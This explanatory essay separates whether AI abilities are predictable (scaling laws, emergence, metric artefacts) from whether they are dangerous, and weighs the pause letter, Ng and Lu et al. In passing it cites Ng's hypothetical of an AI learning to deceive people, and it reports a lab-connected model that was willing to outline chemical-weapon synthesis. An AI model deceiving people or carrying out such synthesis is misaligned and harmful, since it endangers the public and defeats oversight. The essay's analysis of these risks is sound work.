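# Unpredictability and danger as separate questions about AI capabilities

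## What makes an AI ability unpredictable, and what makes one dangerous?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, code or other output by repeatedly predicting what comes next. As developers have trained larger models on more data, the models have acquired abilities that nobody programmed into them, at first simple ones like arithmetic and later software engineering. Researchers call some of these abilities "emergent", usually to mean that they appeared suddenly and that nobody could have forecast them from earlier, smaller models. Whether people can forecast an ability is a separate question from whether it can do serious harm, although in discussions of AI safety the word "emergent" tends to suggest that an unexpected ability is also one to fear. Forecasting an ability requires measurements of earlier models, while estimating its harm depends largely on facts outside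 the model, such as who will use it, against whom, and how well defended the target is.

### Training and prompting

Training starts with a network whose parameters, or weights, are random numbers. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. This "pre-training" takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward it for outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify. They then connect it to tools such as web search.

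CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that programmers specify a model's learning procedure and never enter a fact such as "apples grow on trees". Nobody programs in the model's abilities either, so developers find out what it can do by testing it, mostly after training.

Much of that testing relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to perform a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, without further training. A tester might show the model two film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative", add an unlabelled review, and see whether the model supplies the right label. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, made this approach popular. Prompting can also reveal unexpected abilities. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) observe in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that pre-training does not explicitly include the tasks that people later set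 by prompt, so probably nobody knows the full range of what a given model can do.

### What a scaling law predicts

Training reduces the loss, a measure of average prediction error. If a model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is about 0.69 when *p* is one half and 2.3 when *p* is one tenth. Researchers average this over a large body of text that the model has not seen.

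Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the average loss fell along a smooth curve. For a model with *N* parameters and ample data, they fitted

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

where N₀ is a constant that depends on the text and on how it is cut into tokens. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. For computing power, spent in the best way, the exponent was about 0.050, so ten times the computing power cuts the loss by some 11%, and halving it would take roughly a millionfold increase. Improvement is slow but very regular. Nobody has derived the formula from first principles, however, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local empirical fits, since different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

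The fits have nonetheless supported real forecasts. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began. OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power to fit a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c, where *C* is computing power and *c* is the loss that remains at any scale.

The loss is a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular task, which is what people usually want to know. It averages over a vast number of predictions, most of them about ordinary prose. Sums make up very little of that text, so a model could go from failing at addition to mastering it while the average barely changes. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how performance therefore varies by task as loss declines smoothly, rising steadily on some tasks, leveling off on others, and getting worse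 on a few.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a simple function of loss on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, performance fell with scale, rose and fell, was noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. The same test of common-sense reasoning also gave a clean trend in one laboratory's set-up and an irregular one in another's, where details such as the number of answer choices differed.

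The 39% figure is for one forecasting method applied to one collection of tasks, and Lourie and colleagues expect that better techniques may raise it. There is already some sign of this. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* uses a neural network instead of a fixed formula and predicts accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a conventional curve. But the method extrapolates from earlier scores on a task, so it can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to measure.

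Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI also registered predictions of how often it would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python programming exercises. It based them on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The predictions were close for most of the difficulty levels it tried, although OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed a trend on Hindsight Neglect, a task about whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out. Smaller models had done worse on this task as they grew.

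### Emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues gave the field its standard definition of an emergent ability, one that "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. Their plainest example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, until the score jumped at 13 billion parameters. The score of LaMDA, a Google model, jumped in the same way at 68 billion. Results were much the same for transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, in which a model turns phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

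In another case, experts misjudged what a model was missing. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, given one example, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that a different architecture might do better. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, and the increase in scale was enough for it to score above chance.

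However, model size alone does not reliably predict when an ability will appear. The size required can differ between model families. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion did not, perhaps because of better training data. An ability can also appear without a larger model. Bengio and colleagues describe a sharp improvement in adding large numbers once users prompted models to work step by step.

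Abruptness and unpredictability are different properties, though the word "emergent" covers both. A kettle comes to the boil quite suddenly, but anyone with a thermometer can predict when. A steep rise in a model's score may also be predictable from a finer measurement than the score itself. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews several attempts to make such predictions. One, called PassUntil, measures success rates finely enough to detect a small model's rare successes, which an ordinary test would record as zero, and extrapolates from those. Another trains small models specifically on a task, which makes the ability appear earlier, and uses that shift to estimate where it would appear without the extra training. Researchers also dispute whether the choice of metric creates the jumps. Performance can also be unpredictable without changing abruptly.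 Many of the irregular tasks that Lourie and colleagues found involved no jump, only scores that drifted or scattered so that nobody could extrapolate them.

A claim that an AI ability is predictable therefore needs to specify what can be predicted. OpenAI predicted a loss and a pass rate, which is different from predicting when a model will cross some threshold, and even further from predicting what people will do with the model.

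### What makes an ability dangerous

Safety engineers define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from an international standard and applies it to AI. It distinguishes a hazard, which is a source of risk, from a harm, which is the damage that occurs, and counts a model's capabilities among the hazards. On this account, a capability score is an input to a risk estimate, and an analyst still has to trace how somebody would turn the ability into damage.

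Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write those steps as a product. For a given kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is

E[H] = N × P × h

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the harm done by each success. The contribution of AI is the difference between this figure with AI and the figure without it. Take some invented numbers. A thousand attempts a year, of which 2% succeed at a cost of $500,000 each, come to $10 million. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the total is $30 million, and AI accounts for $20 million of it. The arithmetic is trivial. Reliable values are another matter, and Anterola and colleagues describe their own as illustrative.

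Anterola and colleagues account for access with a multiplier based on how the developer releases the model. They set it at 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers. Restricting the model to vetted users lowers the multiplier. Publishing the weights can push it above 1, since anyone may then copy the model and remove its safeguards. Vulnerability, meaning the condition of the affected people or systems, influences both the chance of success and the damage. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 270 experts, divides vulnerability into exposure, roughly how much contact an organisation has with the hazard, and sensitivity, roughly how badly that contact hurts it. Laws in California and New York offer one benchmark for catastrophic severity, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion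 dollars in damage.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, notes that an attacker can use the ability to find software flaws to break into a system, and a defender can use it to repair the same system first. The same model can therefore lead to different results depending on who uses it and whether the flaw has been patched. If the engineers who maintain a hospital's records software use the model, the likely result is a patch. If an extortion gang uses it while the hospital is running an unpatched version, the result may be cancelled operations. If the hospital has already installed the patch, the gang gains nothing from that flaw.

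Three-digit addition, by contrast, is harmless in practically anyone's hands, because a pocket calculator already does it. Danger depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the AI system than with the other tools available, and an AI's ability to add three-digit numbers provides no uplift.

### Four combinations

The formula for expected harm does not include whether anyone predicted the ability. If danger and predictability are separate in this way, there should be abilities with every combination of the two.

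| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseen** | Solving short Python exercises: OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pass rate from much smaller models | Completing long software tasks, a skill that also serves to write malware: Bengio and colleagues report a steady trend over six years |
| **Unforeseen** | Three-digit arithmetic in GPT-3, as Wei and colleagues describe it | A sudden ability to find and exploit flaws in critical software: a hypothetical case from CSET |

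The claim that an ability can be both foreseen and dangerous needs the most support. In 2019, AI systems could complete software tasks that take a human expert a few seconds. By late 2025, they could complete tasks that take about 30 minutes, with an 80% success rate, and the length had doubled roughly every seven months. Anyone who extended that trend could forecast more capable programming systems, and Bengio and colleagues point out that systems which write functional code also help to create malware. The trend is based on tidy benchmark tasks and can't be used to predict the date of an attack. Whether people foresaw the growth of AI cyber offence has to be checked against the historical record, as it does for biology. But the trend does show that an ability can become more useful to attackers while improving at a steady rate. Writing malware also takes much the same skill as solving Python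 exercises, so an ability can go from harmless to dangerous while improving as forecast.

Larger models are more likely to memorise passages of their training data, which an outsider may then be able to extract. Leaked personal details fall far short of a catastrophe, but the risk grows with scale, without a sudden jump. "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models", the paper by Wei and colleagues that made "emergent abilities" a standard term, gives this example and urges attention to risks that increase with scale "even if they are not emergent".

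Neither property entails the other. An ability can surprise everyone and be harmless, as arithmetic was, and forecasters can predict a dangerous one. These two cases are enough to support the argument, even if the hypothetical entry in the table proves impossible.

This narrow claim is compatible with several views about how the two properties are related in practice. Unforeseen abilities might be dangerous more often than foreseen ones, or less often. Surprise might also make a given danger worse. CSET argues that a sudden jump in a dangerous ability could leave too little time to prepare defences, which in the formula would mean a higher chance of success for each attack. Settling either question requires evidence about actual abilities and defences.

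## Who has inferred danger from unpredictability, or safety from predictability?

People on opposite sides of the AI debate have treated evidence about whether AI abilities are predictable as evidence about whether they are dangerous. In 2023, people who believed that larger models gain abilities unpredictably called for a halt to training them. Other researchers found signs that the abilities were predictable or had an ordinary explanation, and some of them told the public that there was therefore little to fear. Both conclusions require a further premise, which the people drawing them mostly left unstated.

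### Alarm about unpredictable models

The best-known expression of alarm is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It has collected more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They said the laboratories were in a dangerous race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", and that not even the creators of such systems could understand, predict or reliably control them.

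The phrase puts danger beside unpredictability without explaining how one leads to the other. Written out as an argument, it would be:

1. Larger models acquire abilities that nobody can predict.
2. Abilities that nobody can predict are usually dangerous.
3. Therefore, larger models will probably be dangerous.

The letter contains the claim about unpredictability and something close to the conclusion, but not the claim that unpredictable abilities are usually dangerous, which the argument needs. The stronger claim that they are always dangerous is false, because GPT-3's ability to add three-digit numbers appeared suddenly and was harmless. The claim that they are usually dangerous is harder to dismiss, because testing it would require counting how many of them are dangerous.

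The closest thing to a count of unpredictable abilities offers little support for inferring danger from unpredictability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), puts the number of abilities catalogued by Wei and colleagues at 137, including answering questions in Persian, unscrambling words and recognising toxic comments. One of them was, if anything, an improvement in safety. It involved TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. On a multiple-choice version of the test, DeepMind's Gopher did no better than chance at smaller sizes, then jumped to more than 20% above chance at 280 billion parameters. GPT-3 models, by contrast, repeated more falsehoods as they grew, so the harmful trend was the steady one. However, the people who built these tests were mostly interested in ordinary language tasks, so the list can't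 be used to estimate how often an unexpected ability in chemistry or hacking would be dangerous.

The signatories also had other worries, several of which have nothing to do with surprise. They asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and whether people should automate away all the jobs. It is not surprising that a language model can write fluent propaganda. The letter also suggests a more cautious argument than the one above. The signatories held that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the risks will be manageable. If nobody can predict what a system will be able to do, nobody can have that confidence, so developers should wait. This argument is valid, and it doesn't assume that unforeseen abilities tend to be harmful. It does assume that developers bear a demanding burden of proof, and a critic who rejects that assumption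 can accept everything the letter says about unpredictability and still oppose the pause.

Researchers had linked emergence with hazard before the letter. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda, has a section on "Emergent Hazardous Capabilities", although its example of an ability that emerged with scale is GPT-3's arithmetic. The section's reasoning is more modest than its heading: developers can make a model safer when they know what it can do, so they should build tools to foresee jumps in ability and scan models for abilities that nobody has yet observed. Nolfi (2023) drew the connection more directly in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, writing that if nobody can predict the abilities of larger models, those models could acquire dangerous ones "without warning". That is true, but it establishes only a possibility, and models could also acquire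 dangerous abilities that people had predicted well in advance.

*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes that a regulator approve advanced models before sale as American regulators approve aircraft, goes further. It calls emergent capabilities "a significant risk for model safety" because people find it difficult to protect against behaviour that appears rapidly and unpredictably. Its example is solving difficult mathematics problems, an ability that people need protection from only if it helps someone do damage. Because surprises are hard to prepare for, there is reason to think that a dangerous ability would be worse if it appeared unexpectedly, but this is no reason to think that an ability is dangerous because it appeared unexpectedly.

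Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, kept the two properties apart. They defined dangerous capabilities by the harm these could do, such as serious physical harm or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale. Their examples included helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon and carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power. Only then did they introduce what they called the Unexpected Capabilities Problem. Their argument amounts to this:

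1. Some abilities would allow people to cause severe harm.
2. Developers can't reliably predict which models will have these abilities, and can't test a model for everything it might be able to do.
3. Therefore, a developer may release a model without knowing that it has one of them.

This argument does not depend on how often surprises are harmful, since one dangerous ability that nobody looked for would be enough. Anderljung and colleagues also pointed out that surprises continue after release, as when users discovered the benefits of step-by-step prompting. They proposed requiring risk assessments and outside testing before release, and repeating the assessments as people learn more about a model. They also wrote that a specialised system for finding toxic compounds could lead to harms that its makers intended or at least foresaw, and that narrower rules might suit it better. Evidently,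 they did not think an ability had to be surprising to be dangerous.

### Reassurance from gradual progress

Within weeks of the pause letter, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford argued that the apparent jumps came from researchers' choice of metric. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, presented the work as an answer to the letter in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023). The article repeats the signatories' phrase about unpredictable models and suggests that people can perhaps set aside "that particular concern". It also says that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, will be foreseeable, and concludes that nobody needs to worry about stumbling onto it.

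Schaeffer's own claim is narrower. He told the institute that AGI might still have huge consequences for society, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." A reader could accept this claim about warning and still expect the consequences to be terrible. The article also calls the concern a particular one, but its opening describes a fear of unleashing a "completely unpredictable and potentially malevolent actor", and evidence against unpredictability has no bearing on whether that actor would be malevolent.

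In a letter to readers, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that people and machines alike develop most abilities slowly. If an AI ever learned to deceive people deliberately, he reasoned, they would see it coming "from far away and have plenty of time to stop it." He compared this to a game of hide-and-seek with two small children, who tried to mislead him but failed because he could hear them plotting. He accepted that AI would also become more useful for harmful purposes, but thought this would happen gradually too.

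Ng's argument has more steps than the letter spells out:

1. AI abilities, including harmful ones, grow gradually.
2. If an ability grows gradually, people who watch for it will notice it before it does serious harm.
3. People who notice a dangerous ability in time will prevent the harm.
4. Therefore, AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Ng made the claim about noticing conditional on developers continuing to monitor their systems and to do red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails. He offered no support for the claim that people will then act, beyond saying that they will have time. This is the missing premise in the argument from gradual progress, and no measurement of a language model can confirm it because it is about what companies and governments will do.

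One of his examples also counts against the claim about noticing. Ng recalled that the public was astonished when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, although Go programs had been improving for many years. So an ability can be foreseeable and still surprise nearly everyone, because few people were following the trend. Gradual improvement can also be fast. An ability that doubles every few months, as the length of software tasks AI could complete did, can improve smoothly and still advance faster than a legislature can respond.

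### What Lu and colleagues tested

Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Bath, made the most detailed case for reassurance. They first circulated *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* in 2023 and presented it in August 2024 at the main annual conference on computational linguistics. They asked why larger models score better, and in particular whether the models were acquiring an ability to reason that nobody had taught them.

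Researchers had usually tested for emergent abilities by putting worked examples in the prompt. Models are very good at picking up a pattern from examples, even one that contradicts what they have learned. If a prompt labels favourable film reviews "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive", a large model will reverse the label on the next review too. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, showed a model 1 + 3 = 5 and 7 + 12 = 20, then asked for 8 + 3. It answered 12, having inferred that it should add one to each sum. Lu and colleagues argued that a score obtained with such examples measures what a model can do once someone has shown it how. They called in-context learning a confounder, a second possible cause that earlier experiments had not separated from the one of interest.

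Leaving out the examples is not quite enough to remove in-context learning. Most models that the public uses have undergone instruction tuning, further training on instructions paired with suitable responses, and can often do a task from a bare request. The usual account is that the model already had some capacity to reason and tuning gave people a way to communicate with it. Lu and colleagues proposed instead that tuning teaches a model to treat an instruction as if it were a set of examples. Asked for 920214 × 2939, the model would behave as though the prompt had begun with several other solved multiplications, and would continue the pattern. They called this "implicit" in-context learning. They did not claim that a model literally composes the examples, and they left the mechanism for later research.

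To exclude both forms of in-context learning, Lu and colleagues had to test base models, which have had no instruction tuning, and give them no examples. Berti and colleagues report that the experiments covered 22 tasks and four families of models: GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon. Without examples, the models did only marginally better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which a model can pass from memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests command of linguistic form. Earlier researchers had classed 14 of the tasks as emergent. According to *Linkpost*, a forum summary of the 2023 version, only two of the 14 still showed emergence once Lu and colleagues had controlled for these influences. They ran more than a thousand experiments in total.

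| | No examples in the prompt | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | Close to chance on nearly every task | Solves a range of tasks |
| **Instruction-tuned model** | Solves a range of tasks, many of them the same ones | Solves a range of tasks, with the jumps that earlier researchers called emergent |

The main evidence for the theory of implicit in-context learning was the similarity between a base model with examples and a tuned model without them. Lu and colleagues found a large overlap between the tasks that Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model, could do without examples and those that a GPT model without instruction tuning could do with examples. They argued that two very different systems would be unlikely to succeed at the same tasks if each had developed its own ability to reason, whereas a shared reliance on in-context learning would produce this overlap.

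This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because any two reasonably able systems will tend to pass the easy tasks, whatever goes on inside them. Two students who learned algebra from different teachers will also get many of the same questions right. Lu and colleagues also argued that models state falsehoods fluently, are sensitive to the wording of a prompt, and sometimes reach a correct answer through contradictory steps. They suggested that none of this would happen if models could really reason. But people can reason, and they also make things up, misread questions and get the right answer for bad reasons. These failures are evidence that a model reasons unreliably, but they don't show that it isn't reasoning at all.

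The evidence for the result on base models is stronger, and a later study partly supports the idea that instruction tuning mostly makes existing abilities easier to use. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned 90 models based on versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and compared each kind of tuned model with its base model. The tuned models tended to do well without examples on the tasks where their base models did well with them, and the correlation was statistically significant. The researchers also trained some models to write their own examples before answering, then tested how well those examples worked when given to the base model. They concluded that the original training data probably limits what a tuned model can do, with some further influence from the tuning data.

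If a model trained on human writing can acquire only the kinds of ability that human writers have, a safety engineer would learn little from that limit without also knowing which abilities it allows. People already know how to do most of the things that worry safety researchers, and the training data, a large part of the public internet, includes a great deal of computer code, chemistry and advice on persuading people. Nolfi also thought there would be such a limit, but added that it does not resolve the safety problem, since a model might come to exceed human performance at those kinds of ability.

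### From "needs instruction" to "safe"

On their project page, Lu and colleagues wrote that because the models lacked emergent reasoning, people could deploy them "without concerns regarding latent hazardous abilities" or a threat to humanity's survival. By "latent" they meant hidden in the model and able to appear without anyone asking. They put this more strongly in the 2023 version, in a passage that *Linkpost* quotes. There they took the absence of evidence for emergence as "indicative of the complete lack of latent hazardous abilities", which is a lot to conclude from 22 benchmark tasks.

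When the work appeared at the conference, the University of Bath (2024) announced it in broader terms. Its press release said that large language models have no potential to master new skills without explicit instruction and "remain inherently controllable, predictable and safe." The university added that people could keep deploying them "without safety concerns, though the technology can still be misused". These last two claims seem inconsistent unless misuse is not a safety concern.

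The argument in the release has roughly this form:

1. Language models do not acquire complex skills without explicit instruction.
2. Therefore, people can predict and control what the models do.
3. Only abilities that nobody foresaw or asked for are dangerous.
4. Therefore, language models are safe.

The release's reassuring argument requires that only unforeseen or unrequested abilities be dangerous, but the release doesn't state this. The pause letter's argument requires the converse, that unforeseen abilities be dangerous. Refuting the letter's claim about unpredictability removes one reason for alarm, but it doesn't show that the danger has gone, just as the lack of a gas supply doesn't show that a house can't burn down.

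The researchers were more careful than the release, and they would surely reject the missing premise. Iryna Gurevych, who led the work at Darmstadt, said in the same release that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". She said that evidence was lacking for the supposed emergence of complex thinking skills associated with specific threats, and she recommended that future research look at other risks, such as fake news. TU Darmstadt's *LLMs* (2024), the other university's notice, carries the same qualification under a headline that independent, complex thinking is "not (yet) possible". Tayyar Madabushi went further in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, a post for policymakers, writing that the threat machine-written propaganda poses to democracies "cannot be overstated". Everyone expected language models to write fluent English, so Tayyar Madabushi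 was describing serious harm from a foreseen ability.

On the best reading, Lu and colleagues were arguing against one scenario, in which a model acquires skills that nobody wanted, such as planning on its own, and uses them in ways nobody requested. Their experiments are relevant to that scenario because, if the models of the time could not solve a logic puzzle without being shown how, they were unlikely to be devising secret plans. For this purpose, it was sensible to remove the examples from the prompts and test what the models could still do.

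Tayyar Madabushi told the University of Bath that it would be premature to regulate on the basis of "perceived existential threats". In the post, he urged policymakers to focus on existing problems. None of the experiments tested the assumption behind this advice, that a model under human direction can do harm on the scale of fraud or fake news but not of a catastrophe.

Tayyar Madabushi explained that completing a task from examples requires explicit and clear instructions, and that this implies a lack of autonomy. That may be true, but a system that does only what people tell it is safe only if those people are well-intentioned, and a criminal will willingly supply the instructions and any examples that help.

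Two experiments had illustrated this before the press release. Anderljung and colleagues describe one in which researchers told a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Another group connected a language model to the internet, to software for running code and to a remotely controlled laboratory. In some cases the model was willing to outline and carry out workable methods for making illegal drugs and chemical weapons. Both systems followed their instructions, so their need for instructions gave no protection. Neither experiment was an attack, and using a listed molecule as a weapon would still require someone to obtain the ingredients, make the substance and release it.

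Lu and colleagues therefore studied a different question from the one a risk assessor has to ask. When the concern is harm, a capability is what a system can do when someone prompts and equips it. If a base model scores at chance without examples and does well with them, a scientist who wants to know what the model has learned unaided would look at the score without examples. A risk assessor needs the higher score, because an attacker would use the examples.

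One version of the argument from instruction has some merit, however. A model that needs very detailed instructions is of limited use to people who don't know the details. Bonial and colleagues argue that a person who chooses the examples has already done the difficult part, working out which general rule applies, and the model only has to follow it. Such a model would give a novice poisoner little help. It would help an experienced criminal more, mainly by saving time and labour, because one person could use it to write a thousand tailored fraudulent messages in an afternoon. But the protection against novices lasts only as long as models need such detailed instructions.

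Bonial and colleagues also report evidence that models depend on familiar material. In one set of experiments, models did worse when researchers switched arithmetic problems from base ten to base nine, which uses the same logic but seldom appears in the training data. This limitation may well make models less useful for inventing a wholly new kind of attack, but much harmful activity relies on known methods. Fraudsters reuse old stories, and intruders break into computers through types of flaw that security manuals have described for decades.

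### The forecast about reasoning

According to the University of Bath, the researchers also predicted that as language models grew, they were likely to produce more sophisticated language and follow detailed prompts better, but were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills." On the project page, the prediction is only that continuing to increase model size is unlikely, by itself, to produce emergent reasoning.

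The evidence behind the forecast was already dated in August 2024. The models Lu and colleagues evaluated included text-davinci-003, which they described as the model behind ChatGPT without the ability to chat. They could not test GPT-4 because OpenAI had not made its base version available. They expected their findings to hold for GPT-4 anyway, because it also made things up and contradicted itself while solving problems.

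It was wrong as a forecast of what language models would be able to do. Berti and colleagues think later models cast doubt on the relevance of the findings, and they cite some early results. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.4% on a set of school mathematics problems, and OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on a set of doctoral-level science questions, higher than human experts. Over the same period, AI systems also learned to complete much longer software tasks.

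Lu and colleagues could reply that these models do not contradict their claim. Developers did not create o3 by making an older model bigger. Berti and colleagues explain that the newer "reasoning models" undergo reinforcement learning, which rewards them for successful answers, and spend more computation on each problem before responding. Bonial and colleagues hold that good performance on tasks like those a model was trained for is no evidence of general reasoning. On this view, the skill did not emerge, because developers trained models to have it.

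The reply partly defends the theory, but it doesn't support the reassurance. A reasoning model gives its users the same help whether the skill emerged on its own or a company spent heavily to produce it. A skill that developers set out to create is also about as unsurprising as an ability can be. In the 2024 argument, the absence of spontaneous reasoning was grounds for deploying models without worry. The argument didn't allow for companies training models to reason directly, which they did.

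In a version of their paper dated October 2026, Tayyar Madabushi, Bonial and Torgbi still maintain that language models solve problems by extrapolating from training data, with the prompt directing them to the relevant part. But they now restrict this claim to models that work with text alone. They expressly exclude agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, and models connected to tools, because added memory, feedback and computation "can materially alter model capability." These excluded systems are the ones that complete long software tasks and that an attacker would probably choose.

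## If sudden jumps are produced by the choice of metric, are the abilities harmless?

Abilities can be dangerous even if the choice of metric produces the sudden jumps, because changing how a model's answers are scored doesn't change the answers. If a model can write working malware, the malware works whichever metric researchers use. The argument that metrics create the jumps is still a good one, and it matters for whether people can see an ability coming. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which Stanford HAI presented as an answer to the pause letter. They split emergence into sharpness and unpredictability, and argued that a metric can produce the appearance of both in a family of models that is improving smoothly.

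### How smooth improvement becomes a jump

The argument starts from a scaling law. Suppose that the loss on each token, −ln *p*, falls along a power law as the number of parameters *N* grows. The probability *p* of the correct token is then:

p(N) = exp(−(c/N)^a)

Here *c* and *a* are positive constants. As *N* grows, *p* climbs smoothly towards 1.

Now set a task whose answer is *L* tokens long, and award a point only if every token is right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the chance of a point is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times:

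accuracy ≈ p^L

A more lenient rule counts the wrong tokens. On average there are about L(1 − p) of them, which falls in a straight line as *p* rises. For a five-digit answer with one token per digit, the two rules give:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
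| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

Raising per-digit accuracy from 50% to 70% adds 14 points to the strict score, while raising it from 70% to 90% adds 42. On the lenient score, each increase removes one wrong digit.

Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model that gets each digit right 30% of the time will get the whole answer right about once in 400 attempts, so it will usually score zero on a test with 100 questions. Large gaps in size between models also exaggerate the jump. OpenAI offered GPT-3 in four sizes, and the largest, at 175 billion parameters, was 26 times the size of the next largest. With no models in between to plot, even a fairly gradual rise would look sudden.

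Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is false, but they found that the formula still reproduced the general shape of the published jumps.

### The three tests

They first tested the four GPT-3 models on multiplying pairs of two-digit numbers and adding pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, strict accuracy jumped with model size. They then rescored the same outputs by counting the edits needed to correct each answer, and the improvement became smooth. They also went back to the strict rule and generated many more test questions. Even the smallest model then scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as p^L implies. This is the best evidence in the paper because it confirms the formula without changing the metric.

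The next test was a survey of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that was the source of many claimed emergent abilities. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed any sign of a jump. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the cases: exact string match, which is the strict rule above, and multiple-choice grade. That share is meaningful because BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, so jumps could also have appeared under other metrics. With so many combinations of task, metric and model family, a few jumps would probably appear by chance.

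Multiple-choice questions need a slightly different explanation because the model makes only one choice, so errors don't compound. The score depends on which option the model assigns the highest probability. If it gives the correct option 30% and a wrong one 32%, it scores zero, but a tiny shift in those probabilities would give it full marks. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which the scores of Google's LaMDA models had jumped and found that the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth.

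Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no reported jumps. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then counted only the reconstructions whose error was below a cut-off, and with some cut-offs the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified several in a row correctly. These results prove that a metric can create a jump, but they don't show that metrics created the jumps in language models.

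*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* is more cautious in its conference version than in its preprint about attributing sudden jumps to the choice of metric. The preprint describes metric choice as "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities", and the conference version describes it as "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". Both versions warn readers not to conclude that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

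### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

Some jumps remain when researchers use a continuous metric, so the caution was justified. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tested open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. They measured the log-probability of the right answer, which has no built-in threshold. Performance on both tests still stayed flat and then rose sharply.

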